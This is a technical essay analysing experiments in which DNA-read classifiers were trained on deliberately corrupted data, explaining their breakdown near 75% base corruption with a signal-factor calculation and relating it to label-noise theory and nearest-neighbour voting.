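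Agreement broke down only when both probabilities reached about 75%. When one was high and the other low, it fell only a little. This makes sense when the selection rate is low, because if the experimenter selects 25% of the reads, about 4,400 remain untouched, and the classifiers can learn from those even if the rest are noise. The selection rate's threshold near 75% is harder to explain, since about 1,470 reads would still be intact.

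The smaller of the two probabilities predicted agreement fairly well. A model based on it accounted for roughly 83% of the variation (adjusted *R*² = 0.83). But the model predicted far too much agreement once both probabilities exceeded 75%, so it missed the breakdown. Agreement showed little sign of rising again afterwards, perhaps because the tests stopped at 95%.

Training data may also be damaged for only some genomes, because laboratories differ in the quality of their sequences. Karr and Ruane first protected one genome's reads and degraded those of the other two. As the damage increased, all three classifiers assigned more reads to the protected genome, until they assigned every read to it. This happened whichever genome was protected. Karr and Ruane found at most mild evidence of a sudden breakdown, again near 75%.

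Their explanation is that a real validation read looks more like good training data than like noise, even when the good data come from the wrong virus. A COVID read may not look much like Adeno, but it looks even less like scrambled bases labeled COVID. The classifier in this experiment therefore defaults to whichever class has the cleanest data. A user could easily mistake these default predictions for a real abundance of that organism in the sample.

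When they degraded only one genome's reads, the predictions moved away from it and towards the other two. All three classifiers changed behaviour at around 25% with damaged COVID reads, but showed no such change with damaged Adeno reads. With damaged SARS reads, the random forest may have changed at 60% and the other two classifiers near 80%. Each case was run only once, so these differences could be real or accidental.

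### Wrong labels, reversed reads and missing reads

Changing labels instead of bases gave much less orderly results. Karr and Ruane changed the labels of randomly selected reads at 13 levels from 0 to 95%. The random forest's predictions began to diverge among the three classes at about 75%. The neural network stopped predicting SARS at a much lower level and twice swung sharply between Adeno and COVID. The decision tree's predictions hardly changed. Agreement fell and then rose, as in the main experiment, but it seems to have been lowest at a level below 75%.

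The tree could have remained stable without resisting the wrong labels. For most variants, the researchers reported how many reads each classifier assigned to each class and how often the classifiers agreed, but not accuracy. A tree that assigns 2,000 reads to each class after training on clean data could assign the same number to each after training on random labels, yet get most of them wrong. Random label errors affect the three classes almost equally, so they are unlikely to make the tree assign most reads to one class.

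The network's swings may come from its random starting weights. It has one hidden neuron and was trained only once at each level, so it could settle on a different arrangement each time, and SARS could easily lose its place in the middle of the line. Several runs at each level, with different starting weights, would show whether the swings come from those weights or from the wrong labels.

Reversing the order of bases in some of the training reads had almost no effect, as Karr and Ruane had predicted. They tried it because DNA has two strands, and a sequencing machine may read either one. But a read from the opposite strand is reversed and also has each base swapped for its partner, A with T and C with G. The result shows that these classifiers tolerate reversed reads, but it isn't a full test of uncertainty about the strand.

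They next deleted reads from one genome at a time. Predictions of that genome declined smoothly as they deleted more of its reads, for all three genomes and all three classifiers. The neural network stopped predicting the genome once about 70% of its reads were gone. For Adeno, that would leave roughly 590 training reads, compared with about 1,900 or more for each of the others. The network's predictions also oscillated when 75% of the Adeno reads were missing, which the researchers couldn't explain. They found no other sign of breakdown.

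These results fit poorly with two of the researchers' broader statements, that breakdown appears not to depend on the kind of degradation and, in their conclusion, that the different kinds "behave similarly". The threshold at 75% is clear and repeated when they change bases in reads from all three genomes, but it is doubtful with wrong labels and almost absent with missing reads. With reversed reads, there is no decline.

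### Adding irrelevant reads

Adding training data can also harm a classifier, even when every label is right. Karr and Ruane assembled a pool of 491,070 reads from organisms that don't appear in the validation set: 477,357 from *P. gingivalis* (a bacterium associated with gum disease), 12,000 from *E. coli*, 785 from the H5N1 bird flu virus, 475 from human papillomavirus (HPV) and 453 from norovirus. The researchers added each read to the training data with a probability between 0 and 100%, which gave the classifiers up to eight classes to choose from instead of three.

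The table shows how they then classified the 6,000 validation reads, all of which still came from Adeno, COVID or SARS.

| Probability of adding each read | Average number added | Classifier | Adeno | COVID | SARS | Irrelevant classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Neural network | 2,015 | 2,232 | 1,753 | 0 |
| | | Decision tree | 2,097 | 1,958 | 1,945 | 0 |
| | | Random forest | 2,033 | 2,119 | 1,848 | 0 |
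| 0.1% | 491 | Neural network | 1,945 | 2,192 | 0 | 1,863 |
| | | Decision tree | 1,864 | 2,006 | 2,023 | 107 |
| | | Random forest | 2,024 | 2,081 | 1,889 | 6 |
| 1% | 4,911 | Neural network | 0 | 2,467 | 0 | 3,533 |
| | | Decision tree | 1,081 | 2,003 | 1,708 | 1,208 |
| | | Random forest | 793 | 2,173 | 1,640 | 1,394 |
| 10% | 49,107 | Neural network | 0 | 2,610 | 0 | 3,390 |
| | | Decision tree | 0 | 1,653 | 450 | 3,897 |
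| | | Random forest | 3 | 972 | 0 | 5,025 |

The tree and the forest increasingly predicted *P. gingivalis*, and Adeno was the first class to lose predictions. In the main experiment, Adeno instead came to dominate the predictions. Bacterial reads may resemble Adeno more than the coronaviruses to these classifiers, so a separate class for the bacterium would take predictions mainly from Adeno.

The forest assigned almost every read to *P. gingivalis* from the 30% level upwards, and the tree assigned every read to it from 60%. No validation read comes from that bacterium, so the tree's accuracy was then zero. The classifiers failed in much the same way as in the main experiment, but here their default prediction was never correct by coincidence.

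The neural network's figures need more caution. Karr and Ruane write that Adeno and SARS vanish from its predictions as soon as they add any irrelevant reads, but their table shows this only for SARS. The network still assigned 1,945 reads to Adeno at the 0.1% level and 279 at 0.5%, and stopped predicting Adeno only at 1%. The table is the better guide because it gives the actual counts.

The HPV count at the 0.1% level may be a labelling error. All 1,863 of the network's irrelevant predictions at that level were for HPV, almost a third of the validation set. Including each of the pool's 475 HPV reads with a 0.1% chance adds only half a read on average, which is hardly enough to explain so many predictions. The total is also close to the 1,753 reads that the network had previously assigned to SARS, so it seems more likely that the software attached the wrong name to the SARS predictions.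 If the random draw included no H5N1, HPV or norovirus reads, which has a probability of about 18%, SARS would be the fifth and last remaining class in alphabetical order, and looking up the fifth name in the full list of eight would give HPV.

A similar problem may affect higher levels. At 5%, the network assigned 2,923 reads to norovirus and only 204 to *P. gingivalis*, although the training data would have contained about 23 norovirus reads and nearly 24,000 from the bacterium. The researchers don't mention these oddities. Until someone checks the code, the results from the tree and the forest are safer evidence than the network's.

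Agreement among the three classifiers broke down at the 1% level. The network's agreement with the tree and the forest never recovered. The tree and the forest disagreed only mildly with each other, and they agreed again as both converged on predicting *P. gingivalis*.

Karr and Ruane suggest that a classifier wastes its limited capacity when it learns to recognise things that will never appear in its input, though they call this explanation over-simple. The experiment can't separate that effect from class imbalance. *P. gingivalis* makes up 97% of the pool, and at the 10% level its reads outnumber the original training reads by about eight to one. Adding 2,000 reads from each irrelevant organism, where enough were available, would show how much harm irrelevant classes do without such a large imbalance.

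### Mixing two kinds of damage

In the last experiment, Karr and Ruane combined base changes with wrong labels. They selected a share of the reads for damage, then changed the bases in some of the selected reads and the labels of the rest. They varied three settings: the share of reads selected, the share of those that received base changes, and the probability of changing each base. Testing every combination of the chosen values would have required 1,440 runs. They ran 25, chosen by a standard method as the most informative for a linear model.

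They then fitted linear models to predict how many of the 6,000 validation reads the classifiers agreed on. Each coefficient is the estimated change in that number as a setting goes from 0 to 100%.

| Classifiers | Starting value | Share of reads selected | Share with base changes | Probability of changing a base | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and tree | 4,305 | −1,383 | +337 | −366 | 0.64 |
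| Network and forest | 4,819 | −1,157 | +344 | −233 | 0.45 |
| Tree and forest | 4,671 | −1,670 | +516 | −419 | 0.68 |
| All three | 3,965 | −1,934 | +576 | −462 | 0.64 |

Only the share of reads selected had a statistically significant effect. The coefficients for base changes are positive in all four models, so agreement was higher when more of the damage went to bases and less to labels. Karr and Ruane take this to mean that wrong labels are more disruptive, but acknowledge that the effect isn't significant.

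In the individual runs, the answer depends on how badly the bases are damaged. These are the numbers of reads on which all three classifiers agreed when the researchers selected 95% of the training reads.

| Main kind of damage | 5% of bases changed | 85% of bases changed | 95% of bases changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels (95% of selected reads) | 1,555 | 2,031 | 2,179 |
| Base changes (95% of selected reads) | 3,886 | 1,188 | 1,746 |

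With 5% of bases changed, wrong labels reduced agreement far more than changed bases did, as expected when only about five bases in a read of 101 are altered. With 85 or 95% changed, agreement was lower when most of the damage went to the bases. A linear model gives each setting the same effect whatever the values of the others, so it can't represent this reversal. For the run with an agreement of 3,886, the model predicts about 2,650. The researchers found that adding quadratic terms didn't improve the fit. But the probability of changing a base can matter only to the extent that the experiment selects reads and damages their bases. A model would need a term that multiplies all three settings to capture that dependence, and 25 single runs would give only a rough estimate of that term's effect.

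## Calculating the corruption level at which nothing can be learned

A short calculation explains why Karr and Ruane's classifiers broke down when the chance of changing each DNA base was near 75%. For many kinds of damage, there is one corruption level at which the training data contain no information about the classes, and the way their program changes bases puts that level at exactly 75%. Karr and Ruane don't explain the breakdown, but they suggest a more complicated possibility, that 0.75 is the average of some random quantity that depends on which bases the program happens to alter.

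### The signal factor

Suppose each symbol in the data comes from an alphabet of *q* symbols, such as the four DNA bases. With probability *p*, the damage replaces a symbol with one of the other *q* − 1, each equally likely. If a symbol has frequency *f* in the clean data, its frequency *f*′ in the damaged data has two sources. The copies that survive contribute (1 − *p*)*f*. The other symbols, which make up 1 − *f* of the data, each turn into this one with probability *p*/(*q* − 1). Adding the two gives

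*f*′ = (1 − *p*)*f* + (1 − *f*)*p*/(*q* − 1) = *p*/(*q* − 1) + λ*f*, where λ = 1 − *pq*/(*q* − 1).

The term *p*/(*q* − 1) is the same for every class, so subtracting one class's share from another's cancels it and leaves the original difference multiplied by λ, the signal factor. In the DNA study, the base T makes up 40.1% of the COVID genome and 26.1% of the adenovirus genome, a difference of 14 percentage points. Changing half the bases gives λ = 1 − 0.5 × 4/3 = 1/3, so the shares become 30.0% and 25.4%, and the difference shrinks to 4.7 points.

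Random redrawing is another way to describe the same damage. *Binary classification with corrupted labels* (2021) uses it for two classes, where reversing each label with probability ρ is equivalent to replacing it with a coin toss with probability 2ρ, because half the tosses return the original label. With four bases, a quarter of the redraws return the original, so changing 30% of the bases is equivalent to redrawing 40% of them. Changing 75% is equivalent to redrawing all of them, which leaves no information about the original.

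In general, λ reaches zero at *p* = (*q* − 1)/*q*. Every symbol is then equally common in every class, whatever the clean data looked like. At higher levels, λ is negative and the differences between classes reappear in reverse, so a class that originally had more Ts than another now has fewer.

*Comparison of Channels* (Makur and Polyanskiy, 2016) gives the same result in terms of information theory. It describes the damage as a matrix with 1 − *p* on the diagonal and *p*/(*q* − 1) everywhere else. All but one of the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its inputs, equal λ. The matrix has an inverse unless λ is zero, which happens only at *p* = (*q* − 1)/*q*. At any other level, including those above this zero point, anyone who knows *p* can calculate the clean frequencies from the damaged ones. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) calls such damage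 "reconstructible" and finds that label noise is reconstructible except in a few pathological cases, one of which is the zero point.

### Thresholds for wrong labels

Labels are also symbols, with *q* equal to the number of classes. When noise changes a label to a wrong class chosen uniformly at random, the rule gives these values.

| Number of classes | Wrong labels at which λ = 0 | λ at 50% wrong | λ at 100% wrong |
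|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.49 | −0.01 |

With 100 classes, a classifier can in principle still learn when 98 of every 100 labels are wrong, because the right label remains slightly more common than any particular wrong one. If the experimenter draws new labels from all the classes, including the true one, λ is 1 minus the share redrawn, so it reaches zero only when every label has been redrawn and never becomes negative. The same formula applies to the image networks of Tahmassebpur and colleagues, where pixels took random values and accuracy fell to the level of guessing only as *p* approached 1.

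The two-class threshold is the oldest of these results. In 1988, Angluin and Laird introduced a model in which each correct label is reversed with a fixed probability η. They proved that learning is possible whenever η is below 1/2. According to *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, the number of examples they needed grows as a polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η), which is 1/λ for two classes. Kearns and Vazirani explain in their textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* that 1/2 is the limit because every label is then a fair coin toss, and no amount of computation can extract anything from it.

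*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to any number of classes. The proof applies the formula above to the probability that a given input belongs to each class. Suppose an input has a 70% chance of belonging to class A, 20% for B and 10% for C. The table shows how often the input would be labelled A, B or C.

| Wrong labels | λ | Label A | Label B | Label C |
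|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 42.5% | 30% | 27.5% |
| 66.7% | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 80% | −0.2 | 26% | 36% | 38% |

As long as λ is positive, the order of the classes stays the same, so a classifier that picks the most common label makes the same decision as it would with clean data. Priebe and colleagues proved that a neural network can match the best possible classifier at any noise level below the threshold, provided its estimates of the label frequencies become exact as the data grow. They also trained networks on two standard ten-class collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs, and accuracy fell very slowly until the noise approached 90%.

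At 80% wrong labels in the example, the least likely class has become the most common label. A classifier that learns these labels well will answer C and be wrong nine times in ten. This is inverted learning. The classifier has learned a real relation in the data, but backwards, so it gives the right answer less often than chance would. Priebe and colleagues overlook this case when they write that the noise matrix is invertible only below the threshold. Makur and Polyanskiy's result shows that it is also invertible above it. Someone who knew that 80% of the labels were wrong could recover the right answer by choosing the least common label.

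*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) derives the same threshold from the training procedure. Training minimises a loss, which is a penalty for wrong answers. A loss is symmetric if, for any output, the penalties under all the possible labels add up to a constant. For such a loss, the average penalty on noisy labels equals a constant plus λ times the average penalty on clean labels. If λ is positive, the classifier that minimises the noisy penalty also minimises the clean one. If λ is negative, minimising the noisy penalty selects the classifier with the highest clean penalty.

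Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, is not symmetric, and *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) presents a general method for making such losses symmetric. A better loss can help a classifier use the information that remains, but it can't change the corruption level at which nothing can be learned.

Networks that memorise their noisy labels also fall to chance accuracy at this threshold. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) argue in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* that such a network gives wrong answers in the same proportions as the noise. If 40% of the labels are wrong, about 40% of its answers on clean examples will be wrong too, even if the task is easy. Its accuracy declines steadily as the noise increases, while Priebe and colleagues' ideal classifier keeps its accuracy until the threshold.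 With ten classes, both are at 10% accuracy when 90% of the labels are wrong.

### When the errors are uneven

Flip noise has a threshold of 1/2 for any number of classes. If cats are mislabelled only as dogs, "dog" becomes more common than "cat" as a label for cats once more than half of them are mislabelled. Ghosh and colleagues' condition for noise that differs between classes generalises this by requiring the right label to stay more common than any single wrong one. Priebe and colleagues tested flip noise on the same two image collections by changing labels to the next class in a fixed order, and their networks tolerated almost 50% noise.

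The labels still contain plenty of information at that point. With ten classes, a label narrows the answer down to two, which would help someone who knew the pattern of errors. Beyond 50%, a classifier that learns the labels perfectly will give the neighbouring class every time and score zero. The threshold for flip noise is therefore the level at which the best-supported answer changes from right to wrong. It is the level at which nothing can be learned only if there are two classes.

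Two classes can also have different error rates. If a share α of the negatives and a share β of the positives have the wrong label, then λ = 1 − α − β. Suppose 10% of negatives and 60% of positives are mislabelled. Then λ is 0.3, so the labels are still informative. But even an input that is certain to be positive has a positive label only 40% of the time, so a classifier that picks the more likely label will call everything negative. A classifier can therefore start giving every input the same answer well before λ reaches zero. In this case, lowering the cut-off for a positive answer would fix the problem.

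Milder imbalances do less harm. Priebe and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Lugosi that applies when both label error rates are below 1/2. If the rates are 10% and 30%, it implies that the classifier's error is at most twice the lowest achievable error.

If the noise is concentrated, the rule applies to each group of similar inputs separately. Suppose 60% of the labels are wrong in a group that makes up a tenth of a two-class dataset, and all other labels are correct. Then λ within the group is −0.2, and a flexible classifier will learn to swap the two classes there. The overall noise rate is only 6%, so it would not reveal the problem.

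### Why the DNA classifiers break down at 75%

The rule applies to Karr and Ruane's main experiment because the program in Debian's copy of the source code replaces a changed base with any of the other three with equal probability. The alphabet has four symbols, so *q* = 4 and λ = 1 − 4*p*/3, which is zero at *p* = 3/4. Karr and Ruane don't make this calculation, but the formula doesn't include the type of classifier or the read length, which fits their finding that the threshold was the same for all four classifiers and didn't move when they doubled the read length.

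The program never changes the first or last base of a sequence. If Karr and Ruane ran it on each read separately, 2 of the 101 bases always stayed intact, and the average signal would reach zero at about 76.5% corruption instead of 75%. They tested 75% and 80%, which are too far apart to show the difference.

Biologists know the same limit from evolution. In 1969, Jukes and Cantor published a model in which every base mutates into each of the other three at the same rate. Two copies of a sequence that evolve separately become less and less alike, but the expected share of positions at which they differ levels off at 3/4, because unrelated bases still match a quarter of the time. The model's formula for the number of mutations per position, *d*, is

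*d* = −¾ ln(1 − 4*p*/3) = −¾ ln λ,

where *p* is the share of positions that differ. As *p* approaches 3/4, the estimate goes to infinity, because the sequences no longer show how long ago they separated. Evolution can't make λ negative, since a mutated base can always mutate back. Karr and Ruane's program can, because it changes each base at most once and never to itself. At *p* = 0.9, only 10% of the bases keep their original value, fewer than the 25% expected by chance.

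The classifiers work with triplets of bases, and patterns that involve several bases fade faster than single-base frequencies. In the SARS genome, for example, CG makes up only 1.9% of adjacent pairs, although the separate frequencies of C and G would predict 4.2%. This pattern survives only if the information in both positions does, so damage multiplies the 2.2-point gap by λ². Patterns that exist only in triplets shrink by a factor of λ³.

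| Bases changed | Single bases (λ) | Pairs (λ²) | Triplets (λ³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.07 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.008 |

By the time half the bases have changed, the patterns in pairs and triplets are nearly gone, and the classifiers depend mainly on how common each base is. This could explain why accuracy declines gently before the breakdown, since the classifiers lose the pair and triplet patterns first but keep some information from base frequencies almost to the end. Karr and Ruane didn't test which patterns their classifiers used, so this explanation is unproven.

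### Why everything becomes adenovirus

Karr and Ruane also leave open why the classifiers default to Adeno when their training data are "effectively noise". By the formula, the data are noise only when 75% of the bases have changed. At 90%, λ is −0.2, so the differences in base frequencies are as large as at 60%, but reversed.

Karr and colleagues published a table of triplet frequencies in their study of classifier boundaries. Adding the frequencies of all triplets that begin with the same base gives that base's frequency, shown in the first four columns below. The formula gives the other four columns.

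| Genome | A | C | G | T | A at 90% | C at 90% | G at 90% | T at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adeno | 27.3% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| COVID | 27.8% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 40.1% | 24.4% | 27.4% | 26.2% | 22.0% |
| SARS | 28.5% | 20.0% | 20.8% | 30.7% | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.8% | 23.9% |

(A share of 40% is high for the virus that causes COVID-19, whose genome is about 32% T. The published length and composition match HKU1, a coronavirus that causes common colds, so the researchers may have used the wrong genome. The calculation depends only on the frequencies they published.)

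COVID has the most Ts and the fewest Cs in the clean data, but the fewest Ts and the most Cs in the damaged data, where Adeno has the most Ts and the fewest Cs. A classifier trained on the damaged reads will therefore learn to associate many Ts and few Cs with Adeno. The validation reads are clean, and on average those from all three genomes have more Ts and fewer Cs than the damaged Adeno reads, so they all look like Adeno to the classifier, especially the COVID reads. This reasoning applies regardless of how a particular classifier works, so it could explain why all four had the same default.

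The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data, measures the fit more exactly. Values closer to zero mean a better fit. The table shows the average log-likelihood per base for clean reads under models that have learned only the single-base frequencies at 90% damage.

| Source of the clean reads | Adeno model | COVID model | SARS model |
|---|---|---|---|
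| Adeno | −1.3874 | −1.3940 | −1.3894 |
| COVID | −1.3907 | −1.4236 | −1.4016 |
| SARS | −1.3888 | −1.4045 | −1.3941 |

The Adeno model fits the reads from all three viruses best. The margins per base are small, but they add up over a read of 101 bases. An average COVID read is about 28 times as probable under the Adeno model as under the COVID model. An average Adeno read is only 1.2 times as probable under its own model as under the SARS model, so the classifier should mislabel a fair number of Adeno reads. If the bases in a read were independent, it would label roughly 78% of the Adeno reads, 98% of the SARS reads and nearly all the COVID reads as Adeno. Accuracy would then be about 26%, which is worse than always answering Adeno.

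Adeno wins because its base frequencies are the most even. Reversing a small imbalance does a model little harm, but reversing COVID's large one makes the COVID model badly wrong about real COVID reads. Adeno's even base frequencies may also explain why the Bayes classifier of Karr and colleagues, trained on clean data, assigned it 91% of random reads and 93% of *E. coli* reads, but only 46% of reads from human chromosome 1. Karr and colleagues couldn't explain that exception. C and G make up about half the bases in random sequences and *E. coli*, and Adeno, at 47%, is the closest of the three genomes. Human chromosome 1 has about 42%, which is closer to SARS, at 41%.

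Just below 75%, λ is small but still positive, and having many Ts indicates COVID. At 70%, the average clean read from each of the three genomes fits the COVID model best. The calculation therefore also predicts that the classifiers should lean towards COVID shortly before the breakdown and switch to Adeno after it, but Karr and Ruane mention no such switch. At exactly 75%, the base frequencies give no reason to prefer any class, so the default there should depend on chance or on the few bases the program left alone. Several runs at each of 72, 74, 76 and 78% would test both predictions.

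### Testing the rule on the other experiments

When Karr and Ruane damaged only a share *s* of the reads, the average signal factor was (1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − 4*p*/3) = 1 − 4*sp*/3. It reaches zero when *sp* = 3/4, that is, when three-quarters of all the bases in the training data have changed. Since neither *s* nor *p* can exceed 1, both must be at least 0.75. This matches their finding that agreement broke down only when both probabilities reached about 75%.

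The match is only partial, because setting both probabilities to 0.75 gives *sp* = 0.56, which still leaves a signal factor of 0.25. Only 5 of the 144 combinations tested reach the zero point, and all 5 have one probability at 95% and the other at 80% or more. Even when the average is zero, a classifier could still pick out the untouched reads by their unusual base frequencies and learn from them.

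The experiment that mixed base changes with wrong labels gives a better test. In its training data, untouched reads have a factor of 1, reads with changed bases have a factor of 1 − 4*p*/3, and mislabelled reads have a factor of −0.5 if a wrong label is always one of the other two genomes. Averaging the three factors, weighted by each type's share of the reads, gives one number for each of the 25 runs.

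| Combined signal factor | Runs | Reads on which all three classifiers agreed (of 6,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 to 0.99 | 15 | 3,561 to 4,032 |
| −0.41 to −0.09 | 10 | 1,135 to 2,711 |

The two groups don't overlap. A run's group accounts for about 92% of the variation in agreement, compared with 64% for Karr and Ruane's linear model with three settings. If the wrong labels could also match the true ones, the factors would change, but the same ten runs would all have factors below 0.2 and the other fifteen would have factors above 0.8. The experiment supports the combined factor as a measure of damage, but it can't show where the breakdown begins because no run falls between those values.

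When only the labels are corrupted, the zero point for three classes is 66.7%, again provided that the new label always differs from the old one. Karr and Ruane don't say how they chose the new labels, but they report that agreement was lowest at a corruption level somewhere below 75% and then rose, which fits a zero point of 66.7%. If they had drawn the new labels from all three classes, the signal would have kept shrinking up to the highest level they tested, and the rise in agreement would be hard to explain.

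Inverted learning could also explain why the decision tree's prediction counts hardly changed as the labels got worse. At 95% wrong labels, λ is −0.43, and a tree that learned the labels well would almost never give the right answer, but its prediction counts would look the same. A confusion matrix would show whether the predictions were right.

The rule also explains why the threshold stayed at 75% when the training data were already damaged. When reads are damaged twice, the signal factors of the two rounds multiply. Reads that start at 50% damage have a factor of 1/3, and a further round at level *p* makes it (1/3)(1 − 4*p*/3), which is still zero at *p* = 0.75. The factor reaches zero at the same *p* for any other starting level.

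The signal factor can't account for the run that started at 90% damage, in which Karr and Ruane report that the predictions resembled those of the main experiment. The factor is −0.2 before any further damage, so the classifiers should have begun with inverted learning. When the further damage exceeds 75%, the second factor is negative too, so the product is positive. After a second round at 90%, the product would be 0.04, and the base frequencies would again differ in the right direction, though only slightly. The default should then have moved away from Adeno, towards COVID. Karr and Ruane's description doesn't give enough detail to explain the mismatch.

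## How gradual or sudden the fall is, and what decides it

Two classifiers can have the same zero point but decline towards it very differently, as Priebe and colleagues' networks and networks that memorise their noisy labels do. The shape of the decline depends mainly on how many training examples influence each decision and whether their errors cancel out.

### A bare majority is enough

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the most common label among its *K* most similar training examples. Suppose there are two classes, all of an input's neighbours truly belong to its own class, and the experimenter flips each label with probability *e* = 0.4. About 60% of the neighbours still have the right label, and the classifier needs only a majority. For an odd *K*, the probability that it gets one is

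*Q* = Σ *C*(*K*, *n*) (1 − *e*)ⁿ *e*ᴷ⁻ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of right labels, the sum runs from (*K* + 1)/2 to *K*, and *C*(*K*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* neighbours from *K*. A single neighbour gives the right answer 60% of the time, 11 neighbours about 75%, and 101 neighbours about 98%.

| Labels flipped | 1 neighbour | 11 neighbours | 101 neighbours | 1,001 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
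| 20% | 80% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| 45% | 55% | 63% | 84% | 100% |
| 48% | 52% | 55% | 66% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 45% | 37% | 16% | 0% |

Accuracy passes through 50% at the same level of label flipping in every column, so extra neighbours don't move the zero point, but they do make the fall later and steeper. Near that point, flipping one more percentage point of the labels lowers accuracy by about 2.7 points with 11 neighbours, 8 with 101 and 25 with 1,001. The steepness grows with the square root of *K*, so doubling the steepness takes four times as many neighbours. When more than 50% of labels are flipped, larger votes do worse than small ones because they reproduce the reversed relation more reliably.

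A larger *K* helps only if the extra neighbours still resemble the input, which usually requires more training data. Rerunning a study with ten times the data should therefore produce a flatter curve and a sharper breakdown at a slightly higher corruption level.

Most real datasets also contain inputs near the border between classes, and these fail first. If only 70% of an input's 101 neighbours belong to its class, the vote is almost always right with clean labels. With 40% of labels flipped, the right label's expected share is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%, and the vote is right only about 79% of the time. Accuracy on a dataset with many such inputs will therefore decline at noise levels where accuracy on an easy dataset stays flat.

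### Sample size in the DNA experiment

The same reasoning applies to damaged inputs. The genomes in the tables of Karr and colleagues differ in their share of Ts, and base changes multiply each difference by the signal factor, λ = 1 − 4*p*/3. A classifier has to estimate the remaining difference from a limited number of bases. When λ is near zero, about a quarter of all bases are Ts, so the standard error of the difference in T share between two classes, with *n* bases each, is √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75/*n*).

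Karr and Ruane had about 200,000 bases per class, which gives a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. With 2,000 bases, or about 20 reads, the standard error would be 1.4 points. The table shows the corruption level at which each gap has shrunk to one standard error.

| Classes | Gap in clean data | 200,000 bases per class | 2,000 bases per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adeno and COVID | 14.0 points | 74.3% | 67.7% |
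| Adeno and SARS | 4.6 points | 72.8% | 52.7% |

At these levels, the estimated difference still has the right sign about 84% of the time, so sampling error is beginning to matter but learning has not stopped. With the full training set, sampling error hides the difference between Adeno and COVID only at about 74% and above, so the breakdown should come close to 75%. With 20 reads per genome, sampling error would start to hide that difference at about 68%, and it would hide the difference between the two more similar genomes much earlier.

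The calculation assumes that the classifier pools all its reads and uses only Ts. A decision tree divides the reads among its end points, so each decision is based on fewer bases and may fail sooner. Karr and Ruane never combined a smaller training set with base changes, so nobody has tested the prediction for 20 reads.

### Why accuracy slopes before it drops

Accuracy fell steadily from the lowest corruption levels, likely because the experiment damages the training reads but not the validation reads. Sampling error can't explain this early fall, since the classifiers had plenty of data at those levels. For example, a simple classifier could separate Adeno from COVID by the share of Ts in a read, with a cut-off halfway between the two classes' averages in the training data. With clean data the averages are 26.1% and 40.1%, and the cut-off is 33.1%. Base changes in the training reads pull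 both averages, and therefore the cut-off, towards 25%. Once the cut-off drops below 30%, a clean Adeno read with 30% Ts is misclassified as COVID.

The next table gives the calculated accuracy on clean reads of 101 bases, assuming that the bases are independent and that the classifier uses the exact damaged averages.

| Bases changed | Cut-off | Adeno reads right | COVID reads right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
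| 0% | 33.1% | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| 25% | 30.4% | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| 50% | 27.7% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| 74% | 25.1% | 43% | 100% | 71% |
| 76% | 24.9% | 57% | 0% | 29% |
| 90% | 23.4% | 74% | 0% | 37% |

In the model, accuracy declines gradually while the cut-off drifts, then drops abruptly when λ changes sign. Karr and Ruane's curves have the same shape. The model has only two classes and one base, so it can't reproduce their figures. It also leans towards COVID just before the drop, which they don't report.

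Wrong labels do not move the cut-off. Flipping 25% of the labels in each class raises the average for reads labelled Adeno to 29.6% and lowers the average for reads labelled COVID to 36.6%, but the cut-off halfway between them stays at 33.1%. This classifier would therefore keep its full accuracy almost until the zero point. With label noise, accuracy tends to hold steady and then drop suddenly, while damage to the inputs can make the same classifier decline gradually before the sudden drop.

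### Plurality voting with many classes

With more than two classes, the right label needs only a plurality, which means that it must be more common than any other single label. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, derived a formula for the probability of this. If *q*ⱼ is the chance that a neighbour has label *j*, and *n*ⱼ is the number of neighbours with that label, then

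*Q* = Σ *K*!/(*n*₁! *n*₂! … *n*_L!) × *q*₁^*n*₁ × *q*₂^*n*₂ × … × *q*_L^*n*_L,

where *L* is the number of classes and the sum covers only the combinations in which the right label has strictly more votes than every other. Ties count as errors.

The *q* values come from the noise. If γ is the share of examples that the experimenter relabels, then

*q*ⱼ = (1 − γ) *C*(*j*) + γ Σ *P*(*j* | *k*) *C*(*k*),

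where *C*(*k*) is the share of the neighbours that truly belong to class *k*, *P*(*j* | *k*) is the probability that relabelling turns class *k* into *j*, and the sum runs over *k*. The first term covers labels the experimenter left alone, and the second covers the replacements.

Drory and colleagues replaced a fraction γ of the labels with labels drawn uniformly from all the classes, including the true one. With ten well-separated classes and γ = 0.5, the right label has a 55% share and each wrong one has 5%. At γ = 0.9, the right label still leads by 19% to 9%. That lead is reliable in a large neighbourhood, but not among ten or so examples.

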